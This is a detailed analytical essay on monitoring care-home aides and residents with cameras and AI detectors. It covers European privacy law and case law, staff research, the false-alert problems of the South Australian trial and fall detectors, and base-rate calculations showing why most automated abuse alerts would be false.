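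The Board's 2020 guidelines on consent describe an exception in which a film crew wants to record part of an office, and employees who would prefer not to appear can work at equivalent desks elsewhere in the building. Because they can refuse without being disadvantaged, their consent is valid. A care home can't easily offer equivalent work elsewhere, since an aide who avoids every monitored bedroom can't do her job. Consent would also be awkward for the home, because an aide could withdraw it halfway through a shift.

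Private providers usually rely on their legitimate interests instead. They must identify a genuine interest, such as preventing abuse, show they need the monitoring to pursue it, and weigh it against the interests of the people they film. A public body can rely on a task the law gives it, and a home with a statutory duty to record can rely on that duty.

None of these bases requires the aide's agreement, but the home must still tell her what it records, why, and how long it keeps the footage. It can't install cameras to investigate falls and then quietly use them to time her breaks. If it relies on legitimate interests, she can object, and it must then stop processing her data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. It will usually need to assess the risks in writing before it starts large or systematic monitoring. Some countries go further. In Germany, for example, if employees have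 elected a works council, it has a right of co-determination over technical systems that can monitor staff.

Regulators have started to ask care homes why they monitor. *Residential care services will have to declare where CCTV is being used* (Michael, 2026) reports that Irish residential services will have to state where they use cameras and why, and review the technologies they already have. Cameras installed by families are a harder case, because the GDPR exempts purely household activities. In *Ryneš* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice refused that exemption to a homeowner whose camera also covered the street. A daughter who films her mother's room in a care home might not get it either, because staff work there.

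### How the Strasbourg court judged workplace surveillance

Article 8's protection of private life also applies at work. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), an employer read a sales engineer's messages on an account he had opened for work, including intimate ones to his fiancée, and dismissed him for using company resources for personal purposes. He knew the company banned private use, but the Romanian courts had not established whether the company had warned him that it would monitor his messages and might read their content. The European Court of Human Rights found, by 11 votes to 6, that Romania had failed to protect his private life.

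The judgment tells national courts what to examine in such cases:

- whether the employer warned staff beforehand about the monitoring and its nature
- how far the monitoring went, and how many people saw the results
- what reasons the employer had
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked
- what happened to the employee as a result
- what safeguards the employee had

A care home that puts up a CCTV sign and later adds software to rate every aide's lifting may not have adequately informed its staff, because those who know about the camera may not know that software is assessing them.

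In *López Ribalda v Spain* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights rejected, by 14 votes to 3, a privacy claim by five supermarket workers who had been filmed covertly and dismissed for theft. Their manager had noticed stock losses that reached more than €20,000 in one month. The company installed visible cameras at the exits and hidden ones over the tills, but told staff only about the visible ones. After ten days of footage, it dismissed 14 employees, including the five. The court accepted that the lack of warning was serious, but noted that the company reasonably suspected serious misconduct by several people, the filming was short, and the tills were open to the public. It added that the slightest suspicion of wrongdoing would not be enough to justify covert filming.

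A resident's bedroom is much less public than a supermarket till, which strengthens the aide's privacy claim, but assaulting a resident is far more serious than stealing groceries. Two weeks of hidden recording after unexplained bruises would therefore have a reasonable chance of surviving a challenge from staff, though the home would still have to justify filming the resident. A home that ran a hidden camera all year because abuse is always possible would probably lose such a challenge.

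### The EU AI Act

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work from biometric data such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act distinguishes between detecting an expression and inferring a feeling from it, so the ban covers software that concludes from an aide's voice that the aide is angry, but not software that only reports a raised voice. Pain and fatigue count as physical states, so a system that checks a resident's face for pain is not inferring an emotion.

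The European Commission's 2025 guidelines interpret the safety exception narrowly and don't accept general monitoring of stress at work. A supplier that invoked the exception to detect an aide's anger, arguing that this protects residents, would also have to explain why the home needs to monitor her feelings rather than her actions. Detecting blows or shouting would serve the purpose better, because an irritated aide may be gentle and some abusers are calm. It would also intrude less.

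The EU AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, or to make decisions about promoting or dismissing them. An employer that uses one must inform the affected workers and their representatives beforehand, give competent people the authority to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. A worker can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects her. These rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Until then, care workers can still rely on the GDPR and the Act's ban on inferring emotions.

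If a care home starts to rank aides by how fast they answer a fall detector's alerts, the home has changed the system's purpose and may take on the manufacturer's legal duties as well as its own. The detector doesn't become a high-risk employment system just because aides walk past it.

### What managers and staff report

The main American evidence on staff comes mostly from their managers. In *Cameras on beds*, Berridge, Halpern and Levy (2019) analysed an anonymous online survey from 2016, distributed through the newsletters of two linked associations of care providers. Two of its eight questions were open-ended and covered the advantages and disadvantages of cameras in residents' rooms. The 273 respondents worked in 39 states and Washington, D.C.; 55% represented nursing homes, 23% assisted living and 22% both.

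The two mailing lists had 21,986 addresses in total, and little more than 1% of recipients responded. People with strong views may have been the most likely to answer. Berridge and colleagues therefore use the survey to show the range of concerns, not to measure national opinion.

| What respondents wrote about | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Invasion of residents' privacy | 172 |
| Deterring abuse, or settling allegations of abuse or theft | 111 |
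| Improving staff's everyday work | 52 |
| Harm to staff, such as stress or lost morale | 32 |
| Helping with care, such as monitoring or explaining falls | 24 |

Thirty per cent of respondents said that their homes allowed family cameras, and 18.7% knew of at least one in use. Of the 103 homes that allowed cameras or had one, fewer than half required a sign or other notice. More respondents hoped that cameras would keep staff "on their toes" than worried that cameras would demoralise them. Aides might well have answered differently, because they are the ones filmed and their managers hold the footage.

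The Swedish study that Farmer cites, *Experiences of using surveillance cameras as a monitoring solution at nursing homes* (Emilsson, Karlsson and Svensson, 2023), is based on interviews in late 2019 with all 12 night workers, three day workers and a manager at three homes. Of the homes' about 50 residents, 44 had cameras, which night staff viewed from a computer.

At first some workers thought the cameras were recording them for the whole shift, and they were uncomfortable that someone might be watching. One recalled colleagues joking that they had better do their hair before work. Their unease faded when they learned that the cameras didn't record continuously. Staff had a training session of two or three hours, but installation problems then kept the cameras out of use for months, and people forgot what they had learned.

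Once the cameras worked, the night staff liked them. Each worker was usually alone in her department. If several bed alarms sounded together, she could see which came from a fallen blanket and which from a resident getting up, and go to the resident first. Colleagues in other departments could look at her screens while she was busy. But she couldn't tell from the picture whether someone was lying in faeces, and staff still had to go in to check or to comfort a frightened resident.

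The Swedish results provide little evidence about cameras that employers use to find misconduct. Staff controlled the view, each session lasted a few minutes, and a log recorded which worker had looked and when. The manager had also asked the staff to take part, which may have discouraged complaints. Even so, the change in staff attitudes suggests that workers care a good deal about who is watching and why.

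Research on AI and nursing comes mainly from hospitals. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, draws on focus groups with nurses and closely examines three tools, used for scheduling, patient monitoring and record-keeping. It opens with Susan, a fictional hospital nurse whose night combines real nurses' experiences. While she is with one patient, a remote nurse, whose name and location she never learns, sends an alert directing her to another patient who might fall. Wells and Park argue that employers often expect nurses to work with untested tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool makes a mistake. Because Susan is a composite character, her story can illustrate this problem but not show how common it is.

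Other hospital evidence is consistent with this. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) covers a survey in which 65% of hospital nursing professionals reported behavioural tracking. In *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (The Markup, 2026), call-centre nurses at the American health company Kaiser Permanente said that monitoring tools and AI put speed and savings ahead of quality. Care-home aides do more washing and lifting than these nurses, use computers less, and usually have less bargaining power. They might share the nurses' resentment, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

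### Trust, defensive care and recruitment

Berridge and colleagues worry most that constant surveillance could weaken an aide's sense that she is a fiduciary, someone trusted to act in the resident's interests. She could take it as a sign that nobody trusts her, and might come to see the job as a list of tasks to complete on camera. They don't argue that workers have a right to avoid surveillance, or that surveillance is worse than abuse. Their argument is psychologically plausible but untested, and the effect could vary. An aide who is proud of her work may resent a camera in one home but welcome it in another where colleagues get away with cruelty.

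Aides who fear the footage may start to practise defensive care, choosing what looks safe on camera over what is good for the resident. Suppose a woman who is unsteady on her feet likes to walk to the window. An aide who lets her go risks appearing in a recording of a fall, whereas nobody is likely to review a recording of the woman sitting in her chair. Some evidence for this comes from a study by Woolrych and colleagues, cited by Berridge and colleagues, in which staff who reviewed videos of falls began to consider restricting residents' activities. *Attitudes Towards Remote Monitoring for Falls Prevention* (Stephen, Pu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 35 studies of video monitoring to prevent falls, also describes concerns about liability, though only eight of those studies took place in aged care.

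Care homes have good reason not to put off applicants. Levy and colleagues cite figures from the mid-2010s or earlier showing that American nursing assistants earned a median of $11.87 an hour, were injured at 3.5 times the rate of the typical worker, and had an annual turnover of between 43% and 86%. Some managers in the survey feared that cameras would make it even harder to keep staff. Cameras might also drive away a few people who are unsuitable for care work. But none of the three studies compared recruitment or resignations in homes with and without cameras. The Swedish interviewees had worked in elder care for at least five years, and for 20 on average, so we can't learn much from them about newcomers or people who had already left.

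### Footage that clears a worker

Workers have their own reasons to want a recording. An aide accused of stealing a ring from a resident with dementia may have no witness, and the resident may sincerely believe that the aide took it. One administrator in the survey by Berridge and colleagues had investigated several allegations of abuse or theft, found most of them unfounded, and thought a camera could have provided much-needed verification. A recording could shorten an innocent aide's suspension from six weeks to one day.

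Footage can clear an accused care worker only if it still exists and she can get it. The family or the provider usually controls the recording, and a short clip can leave out the moment that explains what she did. A relative who has decided she is guilty has little reason to look for that moment. A fair system would therefore let an accused worker ask for footage as easily as her accuser can.

### From an alert to a disciplinary hearing

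Suppose Grace is a night aide in a care home where software checks bedroom camera footage for rough handling. One morning it sends the manager an alert labelled "possible physical abuse", with a 12-second clip of Grace seizing a resident by both forearms. The manager suspends Grace and calls her to a hearing the following week, by which time the resident, who has dementia, can't say what happened.

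Grace remembers the resident sliding off the edge of the bed. To show this, she needs the full recording, including the minutes before and after the 12-second clip. She should ask the home in writing to preserve it before the system deletes it. In Minnesota, the right to see the evidence would help her only if a resident's or family's camera had taken the footage, and even then it might cover only the clip. Under the GDPR, she can ask any employer for a copy of her personal data, though the employer may have to blur the resident. The home normally has a month to reply, so her hearing could come first unless she persuades the manager to postpone it.

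Grace also needs to know what triggered the alert, which may have been a fast movement towards the resident, contact with the resident's arms, or a cry. If fast movement alone was enough, the alert is a good reason to look at the recording but adds nothing to what it shows. She should ask what the software measured, whether anyone had recently changed its settings, and how often similar alerts had turned out to be false. If the manager doesn't know, the supplier has to answer. Without these answers, the word "abuse" could influence the decision at the hearing even though nobody there can explain why the software displayed it.

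Finally, a person has to make the decision. In hospitals, an alert can quickly become an instruction. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes an automated sepsis warning that led a charge nurse in Nevada to tell a colleague, Adam Hart, to take a patient to a room immediately. A manager who suspends every aide the software flags is following the software in much the same way, even if the manager signs each suspension letter.

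The GDPR restricts decisions that have serious effects and are based solely on automated processing. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score counts as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Grace could argue by analogy that a decision is still automated if the manager merely signs off on the software's conclusion. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court held that people subject to automated decisions have a right to a clear explanation of how the system used their data. If the manager really does review the case, these particular rights don't apply, but Grace gets the human review they were meant to secure.

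In a proper review, someone with the authority to drop the case would watch the whole recording, hear Grace's account and read the resident's care plan. Ideally that person would watch the footage before seeing the software's label, since a reviewer who expects abuse may mistake a hurried rescue for it. Grace should also have a companion at the hearing. British employees have a legal right to bring a colleague or union representative, and unionized American workers can have a representative at an interview that might lead to discipline.

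Many American aides would get no hearing before being dismissed, because most private employers there can dismiss staff without giving a reason. Federal rules do require a state to offer a nursing-home aide a hearing before it records a finding of abuse in its nurse aide registry. Such a finding normally bars her for life from working in nursing homes that take Medicaid or Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. She would therefore have more protection against this ban than against dismissal, but the home might have deleted the recording before the state hearing.

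### Understaffing and the case for closer scrutiny

Critics of cameras argue that they lead reviewers to blame individual aides for conditions that employers and governments created. If one aide has 12 residents to care for in an eight-hour shift, she has 40 minutes for each, assuming she takes no breaks and there are no emergencies. A camera in one bedroom will show a resident waiting in wet clothes, but not the three other people the aide was helping. A reviewer who sees only that room may record neglect by the aide when the provider had employed too few people.

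Nursing home staffing levels are disputed in the United States. The federal government rescinded its minimum staffing requirements for nursing homes (Nursing Home Abuse Center, 2026). In Virginia, where officials were considering a state standard, a nursing assistant told Layne (2026) that current staffing was "nowhere near adequate". National Nurses United (2023), a union, argues that employers use automated monitoring to cut labour costs and replace in-person care. Stephen and colleagues found that hospitals often introduced remote video monitoring because they were short of staff, and none of the studies reported a net increase in staff after hospitals added technicians to watch the screens.

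These are good reasons to doubt that monitoring can make up for missing staff, but not to conclude that aides should work unobserved. Short staffing can explain why a resident waited an hour for help, and it may partly explain why an exhausted aide handled her roughly. It doesn't explain theft or sexual assault, which most workers under the same pressure never commit.

The case for closer scrutiny is that aides undress and wash people who may be unable to resist, call for help or remember what happened, usually behind a closed door. Few other workers have so much power over someone else's body with so little supervision. People in such positions already face background checks and duties to report abuse, and it is reasonable to expect aides to accept some loss of privacy as well. But they can reasonably refuse monitoring that serves a purpose other than protecting residents, such as timing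 their breaks, or that denies them a fair chance to answer an accusation.

Monitoring aides is also easier to defend when the same footage can count against their employer. If a reviewer sees one aide attempt a lift that needs two people, the report should include the rota for that shift and go to whoever sets staffing levels. If the provider retrains the aide but leaves the rota unchanged, another aide will probably attempt the same lift alone.

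## How automated systems raise alerts and how often they are wrong

Monitoring software, unlike a human reviewer, usually has only sensor readings of light, distance, heat or sound and a rule for when to send an alert. It has to infer from those readings whether a resident needs help or someone is hurting them.

### From sensor to alert

An alert starts with a physical measurement. An ordinary camera records light. *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection* (Kamo, Oyama and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a depth camera in a Japanese care home. The camera emits near-infrared light and measures distances from the reflection, so it also works in the dark. Thermal sensors measure heat, and pressure sensors under a mattress can distinguish lying from sitting, as *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice*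 explains. Radar uses reflected radio waves. According to *Non-Contact Fall Detection System Using 4D Imaging Radar for Elderly Safety*, it can detect motion and posture in low light and through furniture without producing images that identify anyone. Sensors that collect less detail intrude less on privacy, but they also give the software less information. For example, radar readings of an aide leaning over a resident don't include the aide's expression or words.

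The software then finds the people in the scene and estimates the positions of their joints. The system in *A new design of a fall detection system integrating landmark identification* (2026) locates 33 points on the body, such as shoulders and hips, in each frame of 30-frame-a-second video, and groups the frames into one-second windows. The result is a moving stick figure, which leaves out most of the surroundings. *TaFall* (2026), a study of a thermal fall detector, notes that a person sitting on a chair or lying on a bed appears suspended in space because the sensor doesn't register the furniture.

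Next, the software classifies what the person is doing. Many systems learn from examples that people have labelled as falls or ordinary activities. Others learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it. *Privacy-Protecting Behaviours of Risk Detection in People with Dementia using Videos* (2022) describes software trained on about 21 hours of normal activity among care-home residents with dementia, then tested on nine hours that included about 23 minutes of agitation or aggression.

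Software that learns from normal footage does not need many examples of rare events, but the unusual events it flags are often harmless. *Implementation Outcomes for Agitation Detection Technologies in People with Dementia* quotes a warning that large equipment moving through a room would set off such a system. The software can also miss abuse. If an aide is rough with residents every morning and the training footage includes those mornings, the software will learn to treat rough handling as normal.

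Whichever method it uses, the software typically gives each short stretch of video a score and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold detects more falls but also produces more false alerts. *From zero-target transfer to target-site personalization* (Ryu and Jung, 2026) measured this trade-off for three models. At thresholds that flagged about 1% of the five-second clips without a fall, the models detected 30%, 51% and 52% of the falls in one dataset. At that 1% rate, the software would wrongly flag about 173 of the 17,280 clips a camera records in a day. A working system merges neighbouring clips into one alert, which reduces the number of false alerts.

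Someone has to check the alert. Night staff in the Swedish homes did so on camera and, according to Emilsson and colleagues, stayed out of the room if they could because the doors banged and woke people. A prototype from the company Senecta asks "Are you okay?" through a speaker. That could work for a person living alone who can answer, but a resident with advanced dementia may not understand the question.

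The human check fails if staff get so many false alerts that they stop responding. It can also fail if they trust the system so much that they stop making their own rounds. Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry* reports on Oxevision, a camera system that monitors movement and can measure pulse and breathing. Half of England's mental health trusts have used it. Campaigners have told the Lampard Inquiry, which is examining deaths among mental health patients in Essex, that staff relied on the cameras instead of checking patients in person, and that some patients died as a result. The inquiry is due to decide whether to make interim recommendations about the system.

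### What models that describe video add

Vision-language models take a video and a written question, and they answer in words. A developer can change what the system looks for by rewriting the question, without collecting thousands of new examples. The alert can also describe the event as well as label it. A manager who reads that an aide "pulled the resident up by one arm" knows what to look for in the footage, which the label "possible physical abuse" would not tell them.

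Families can already buy cameras that send automated alerts. LiveNews.co.nz's *Hello Ello launches with AI care camera* (2026), a company press release, describes a camera for private homes that sends a plain-language alert within 60 seconds and a summary of the day each evening. It lists alerts for falls, fainting, wandering, smoke and distress, but doesn't mention abuse.

The flexibility of these models also makes them sensitive to wording. In *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, Junca and Junca (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on low-resolution thermal video of staged falls. Their instruction included a cautious sentence saying that a person who goes out of view has not fallen. Among people whose recordings were set aside for testing, the model detected 69% of falls with that sentence and 83% without it. Whoever writes the instruction therefore also sets a threshold for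 detecting falls, but there is no number that a care home could inspect or compare.

Junca and Junca also repeated identical requests to the model and got conflicting verdicts on 4% of the clips, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. When the model did report a fall, its explanation placed the fall within a second of the true landing 99% of the time. That helps a reviewer find the right moment, but it doesn't show that the model would be equally reliable in explaining why one person grabbed another. A manager may also find a fluent explanation more convincing than a bare score.

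Context is a harder problem. *SmartHome-Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on whether 1,203 clips from home cameras showed anything abnormal. The best model was right 79% of the time after the researchers gave it a list of rules and had it review its first answer. The models date from 2024 and newer ones have overtaken them, so the score is a poor guide to what software can do now. The researchers also found that the models often went wrong because they didn't know who the people were. A dog running up to a man could be greeting its owner or fending off an intruder. A man sitting on a resident's bed at night might be her husband, an aide or a confused resident from the next room, and software can't tell which through better image recognition alone.

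### How observable different events are

Some harmful events have a distinctive physical form, and others depend almost entirely on what people meant or what they failed to do.

| Event | What a sensor can register | What else looks or sounds like it |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | A body drops and stays near the floor | Kneeling, sitting down heavily, lying down on purpose |
| Scream | A sudden loud, high sound | Television, pain, a resident who often calls out |
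| Rough handling | Fast movement and contact between two people | A hurried transfer, catching someone who slips |
| Missed visit | Nobody enters the room for some hours | Care that took place in another room |
| Verbal humiliation | Words and tone of voice | Joking, or speaking loudly to someone hard of hearing |

A fall is the easiest of these to define, but software still gets it wrong. In Ryu and Jung's examples, a model missed a person who collapsed slowly from a chair and flagged another who knelt down on purpose. All three models also kept reporting new falls while someone was still lying on the floor. At their standard threshold, they flagged 8% to 15% of clips recorded more than two minutes after a fall. The researchers counted these alerts as errors, though the person on the floor might well have needed help.

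A microphone can detect a scream even when the camera's view is blocked, but the sound doesn't reveal whether pain, confusion or a slap caused it. A frightened resident may also stay silent.

A missed visit is probably the most reliable automatic sign of neglect, and detecting one requires very little interpretation and no pictures of the resident. A door sensor can show that nobody entered between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. If the software also has the care plan, it can report that staff should have turned the resident at 2 a.m. But if an aide opens the door, looks in and leaves without turning the resident, the log will still record a visit.

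Verbal humiliation is the hardest form of abuse to detect. An aide can quietly tell a resident that her children never visit because they don't love her, without making any unusual movement or noise. To flag this, software would have to transcribe the words, identify the speaker and recognise that the remark is cruel. A speech model might manage it, but it would have to process every conversation in the room.

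Rough handling is particularly hard to detect because good care often involves force. To move a resident from her bed to a chair, an aide stands close, reaches around her and pulls her forward. Seen from a ceiling camera, their bodies overlap, so the software may lose track of an elbow or attach one person's arm to the other. The camera also measures position and speed but not pressure, so a grip that bruises a resident can produce the same stick figure as one that steadies her. If she cries out because her joints are stiff, the sound makes a careful lift seem more violent.

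Restraint is even more ambiguous. Two aides might hold a resident's hands for a few seconds to stop her pulling out a catheter. Whether they were right depends on how serious the danger was, whether they had tried to calm her, and whether they let go once the danger had passed. Somebody who knows the resident could judge this from a few minutes of footage and her care plan, but a detector that scores short clips may analyze only the moment when the aides took hold.

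Automated systems can also miss serious abuse, because some of it looks gentle. A sexual assault during washing may differ from ordinary intimate care only in where a hand goes and how long it stays there. An aide who puts a drink just out of a resident's reach makes no movement that a detector would flag.

### Tests on abuse itself

Researchers have tested software on abuse far less than on falls. Zhao and colleagues' collection includes elder abuse, which they define as abusive or rough behaviour by caregivers towards older people, including verbal abuse. However, they report accuracy for senior care as a whole, a category that also contains falls, signs of distress and routine activity, so a good score could come mostly from recognising falls.

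The clips also differ from what a care-home camera would record. The researchers found them on YouTube with searches such as "elderly rough caregiver", and people who upload such footage probably choose the clearest cases. Just over half of all the clips in the collection show something abnormal, whereas nearly all the footage from a care home shows ordinary care.

The dementia recordings in *Privacy-Protecting Behaviours of Risk Detection* come from a more relevant setting. Researchers collected 600 days of video from 17 participants and labelled the residents' agitation and aggression. Software trained on these labels could alert staff to separate two residents who are fighting. But if a resident hits an aide who has just wrenched her arm, the same software would flag the resident rather than the aide.

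Published field results for care-home products show only that they can detect falls, with varying success. None of the field studies described below reports how often a system detects abuse by staff, so a supplier's accuracy on falls is not evidence that its product will protect residents from such abuse.

This gap will be hard to close. Volunteers can fall onto a mattress hundreds of times, but healthy actors staging rough handling don't reproduce the way a frail person stiffens, cries out or goes limp. Investigators hold real recordings, including those from Muckamore Abbey, but they can't easily share footage of identifiable victims with software companies. A provider could ask a supplier to test its product on many hours of ordinary washing and lifting in the provider's own homes. That would measure false alerts, but not the share of abuse that the product detects.

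### South Australia's trial

The best-documented attempt to use software to detect both accidents and abuse in care homes took place in South Australia. It followed a 2015 case in which a daughter's hidden camera exposed a carer's abuse at an Adelaide nursing home, according to InDaily's *Thousands of false alerts in ‘botched’ aged care CCTV trial*. The state health department, SA Health, ran the trial from March 2021 to March 2022 at two of its sites: the aged-care service at Mount Pleasant District Hospital and Northgate House, a specialist residential mental health service.

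The government originally planned a larger trial, in at least five homes and with Care Protect involved, according to a parliamentary question recorded by the Parliament of South Australia (2022). Care Protect withdrew, citing concerns about its intellectual property, and a local company, Sturdie, worked on the trial that went ahead.

The project team installed cameras and microphones in common areas and bedrooms. InnovationAus' *‘Botched’ aged care AI camera trial generates 12,000 false alerts* reports that the bedroom devices recorded only with consent, which residents or their guardians gave for 41 of the 57 residents (72%). Residents could change their minds at any time, according to sen.news. The software looked for falls, calls for help, screams and certain other movements. When it detected one, it texted an independent monitoring centre, whose operators then contacted staff at the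 home.

Over the year, the system produced more than 12,000 alerts that nobody could verify. iTnews' *South Australia's aged care AI trial produced 12,000 false alarms* reports that SA Health and the two sites had expected up to ten false alerts a day and received about three times that number. Some of the unverified alerts may have been real, since a resident might have stopped screaming by the time an aide arrived. But the consultancy PwC, which evaluated the trial, found that a high percentage of them were triggered by staff crouching.

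Care workers often drop to one knee to help a resident stand or to talk to someone in a chair, and the software treated this as a kind of fall. In October 2021 the project team added a "sit fall" category to deal with crouching, but false alerts jumped. The health minister at the time told the Parliament of South Australia (2021) that somebody flicking a bin liner had also set off the sensors.

There were about 33 false alerts a day, and even five minutes on each would take nearly three hours of staff time. Workers complained that the alerts delayed residents' care and medication. Some were upset that a trigger labelled "violence" kept going off, because it implied that they were abusing residents. The label later became "assist". Partway through the trial, the sites became able to pause the alerts. In the final months, staff could no longer respond to every alert, and at least once they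 failed to respond to one about a resident who had fallen.

InnovationAus reports that the software detected 22% of actual events by the end, up from 2% at the start, which would mean it still missed nearly four out of five. The figures might instead describe the share of alerts that were true, in which case nearly four out of five alerts were still false. Neither result would be good enough for a nurse who has to decide whether to interrupt another resident's care to respond to an alert.

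PwC found no evidence that the system had made care better or worse. It advised caution about its findings because it hadn't assessed what the technology could do in other circumstances, and because the project might have allowed too little time to adapt the software to a care home. Calibration alone took four months, according to the Parliament of South Australia's *Aged-Care CCTV Trial*. The false alerts didn't bother most residents, and some found the extra visits comforting.

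The trial cost A$839,564. The equipment stayed on the walls afterwards, switched off. Dementia Australia's *Review into technology and closed-circuit television in aged care* (2022) concluded that there was too little evidence to support broad use of surveillance in care homes, but accepted that cameras might suit individual cases.

### Newer field results

The South Australian system is more than four years old, and later systems have done better in some respects. The table compares results from rooms where people lived.

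| Test | Setting | Falls detected | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamo and colleagues, depth camera | Japanese care home, 2022–23 | 39 of 74 real falls | About 47 in 6,272 hours |
| Junca and Junca, Gemini with cautious instruction | One bedroom, 2026 | 4 of 9 staged falls in view | None in 76 hours |
| Junca and Junca, Gemini without the cautious sentence | Same bedroom | 9 of 9 staged falls in view | None in ordinary living, but it counted deliberate lying down as a fall |
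| Junca and Junca, two conventional detectors | Same bedroom | Not compared here | 14.2 and 23.9 a day |
| *TaFall*, thermal sensor | Four rooms in two care homes, 27 days | Not tested in these rooms | 0.00126% of samples |

Kamo and colleagues' study is the most informative of these because the falls were real. Two researchers watched all the recordings without knowing what the software or the staff had reported. The software detected 53% of the falls, while staff had recorded 28%. After an update, the software detected 68% of the falls in a further group of residents. The share of its alerts that were correct was 45% overall and 42% after the update.

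On those figures, each room produced a false alert about once every five or six days. A home with 41 monitored bedrooms, as in South Australia, would get about seven a day at that rate, within the ten SA Health had expected. The comparison is rough because the South Australian system also covered common areas and listened for screams. The Japanese study also involved only seven people, with Parkinson's disease or related conditions, and excluded anyone who had severe dementia or could not consent.

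Those residents fell unusually often, more than once per room every four days. This made the software's precision higher than it would be where falls are rarer. If they had fallen a tenth as often, and the software had raised the same number of false alarms, its precision would have been about 8% instead of 45%.

Junca and Junca's results suggest that a language model can remove most of the false alerts that simpler detectors produce. Conventional detectors trained on laboratory recordings found nearly every fall in those recordings but raised repeated false alerts in an ordinary bedroom, while the model raised none in 76 hours. That is a short test, and the researchers calculate that the model's true rate could be as high as 1.2 false alerts a day, or 49 a day across 41 bedrooms. They also work for the company that makes the prototype, staged the falls themselves and tested it in only one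 room.

The very low false-alert rate in *TaFall*, 0.00126%, also needs careful interpretation. The system analyses 20 heat images a second, or about 1.7 million a day. If each image counted as a sample and someone was always in view, that rate would mean about 22 mistakes a day for each sensor, although several might belong to the same event. The causes of false alerts included people picking things up, a warm patch left on a bed, and a backpack that hid its wearer's body heat.

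Local training may help, as PwC suggested. Ryu and Jung took models trained on eight video collections and gave them a few labelled clips from a ninth. With five clips of falls and five other clips, some models improved, but the best model became slightly less accurate. A care home would have to record five falls by its residents before it could try this.

Many published accuracy figures still come from laboratories. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, a November 2026 review, includes a wearable device that scored 100% in a test where seven people performed 35 simulated falls and 70 other actions. Stephen and colleagues found only small pilot studies of automated video alerts, and just two of the eight care-home studies they reviewed covered such systems.

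Detecting more falls doesn't necessarily make residents safer, because an alert that comes after a fall can't prevent it. *Reduction of Time on the Ground Related to Real-Time Video Detection* followed six Californian homes for people with dementia that introduced bedroom cameras from the company SafelyYou, and found that the alerts were associated with shorter waits for help. But *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, a 2025 review, found no confirmation that detection systems reduce the number of falls or injuries. A 2026 hospital study, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention*, found no significant link between AI monitoring and injuries from falls.

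### Why most abuse alerts would be false

Abuse is presumably much rarer than falls were in the Japanese study, and rarity alone can make most alerts false. Suppose staff in a large care home have 1,200 care contacts a day (occasions when a worker washes, feeds, moves or otherwise attends to a resident), and one in 10,000 is abusive. Also suppose the software detects 90% of abusive contacts and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. Nobody has shown that a real product performs this well on abuse.

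On an average day there are 0.12 abusive contacts, or about one every eight days. The software detects 90% of them, which gives 0.108 true alerts a day, or one every nine days. It also flags 1% of nearly 1,200 ordinary contacts, which gives about 12 false alerts a day. The precision is therefore:

0.108 ÷ (0.108 + 12) ≈ 0.9%

More than 99% of these alerts would come when no abuse took place, even though the software detects nine out of ten abusive contacts. Over a year, the home would get about 4,400 false alerts and 39 true ones, and the software would miss four or five abusive contacts.

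For half of the alerts to be true, the software could raise only 0.108 false alerts a day, which means flagging no more than about 0.009% of ordinary contacts, or one in 11,000. It would have to make about 110 times fewer mistakes than in the original example while detecting abuse just as well.

The result depends heavily on how common abuse is, which depends on what counts as abuse. If the software also looks for sharp words and careless handling, one contact in 1,000 might qualify.

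| Ordinary contacts flagged | False alerts a day | Precision if 1 in 10,000 contacts is abusive | Precision if 1 in 1,000 is abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 | 0.9% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 1.2 | 8% | 47% |
| 0.01% | 0.12 | 47% | 90% |

A broader definition improves precision only if the software remains equally accurate. It probably wouldn't, because sharp words are harder to recognise than slaps.

Alerts with low precision can still be useful. An alert raises the chance that a particular contact was abusive from 0.01% to about 0.9%. If each of the 12 daily alerts comes with a 30-second clip, one person can watch them all in six minutes, about as long as Care Protect's reviewers spend on a single resident's room. The clips would show 90% of the abuse in the whole home, though the reviewer would still have to recognise it.

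Whether this precision is acceptable therefore depends on what happens after an alert. A precision of 0.9% may be acceptable if a trained reviewer quietly watches a clip, but it is far too low to justify rushing a nurse to the room or suspending an aide. Even the reviewer will see about 110 harmless clips for each abusive one, and after several weeks of watching hurried transfers, she may stop expecting to find abuse.

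### Combining alerts about one worker

A pattern of alerts can be more informative than any single alert. Suppose one aide commits all the abuse in this home. She has 200 care contacts a week, or 10,000 over 50 weeks, and about 42 of them are abusive. The software detects 38 of those and wrongly flags about 100 of her ordinary contacts, for a total of about 137 alerts. A colleague with the same workload who never hurts anyone would average about 100 alerts and would have about a one in 4,000 chance of reaching 137.

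This approach takes a long time to work. After five weeks, the abusive aide would have about 14 alerts and her innocent colleague about 10. More than one innocent aide in ten would reach 14 alerts by chance, so a manager who acted on that difference would accuse many innocent aides. Waiting for stronger evidence would leave residents with an abusive aide for most of a year.

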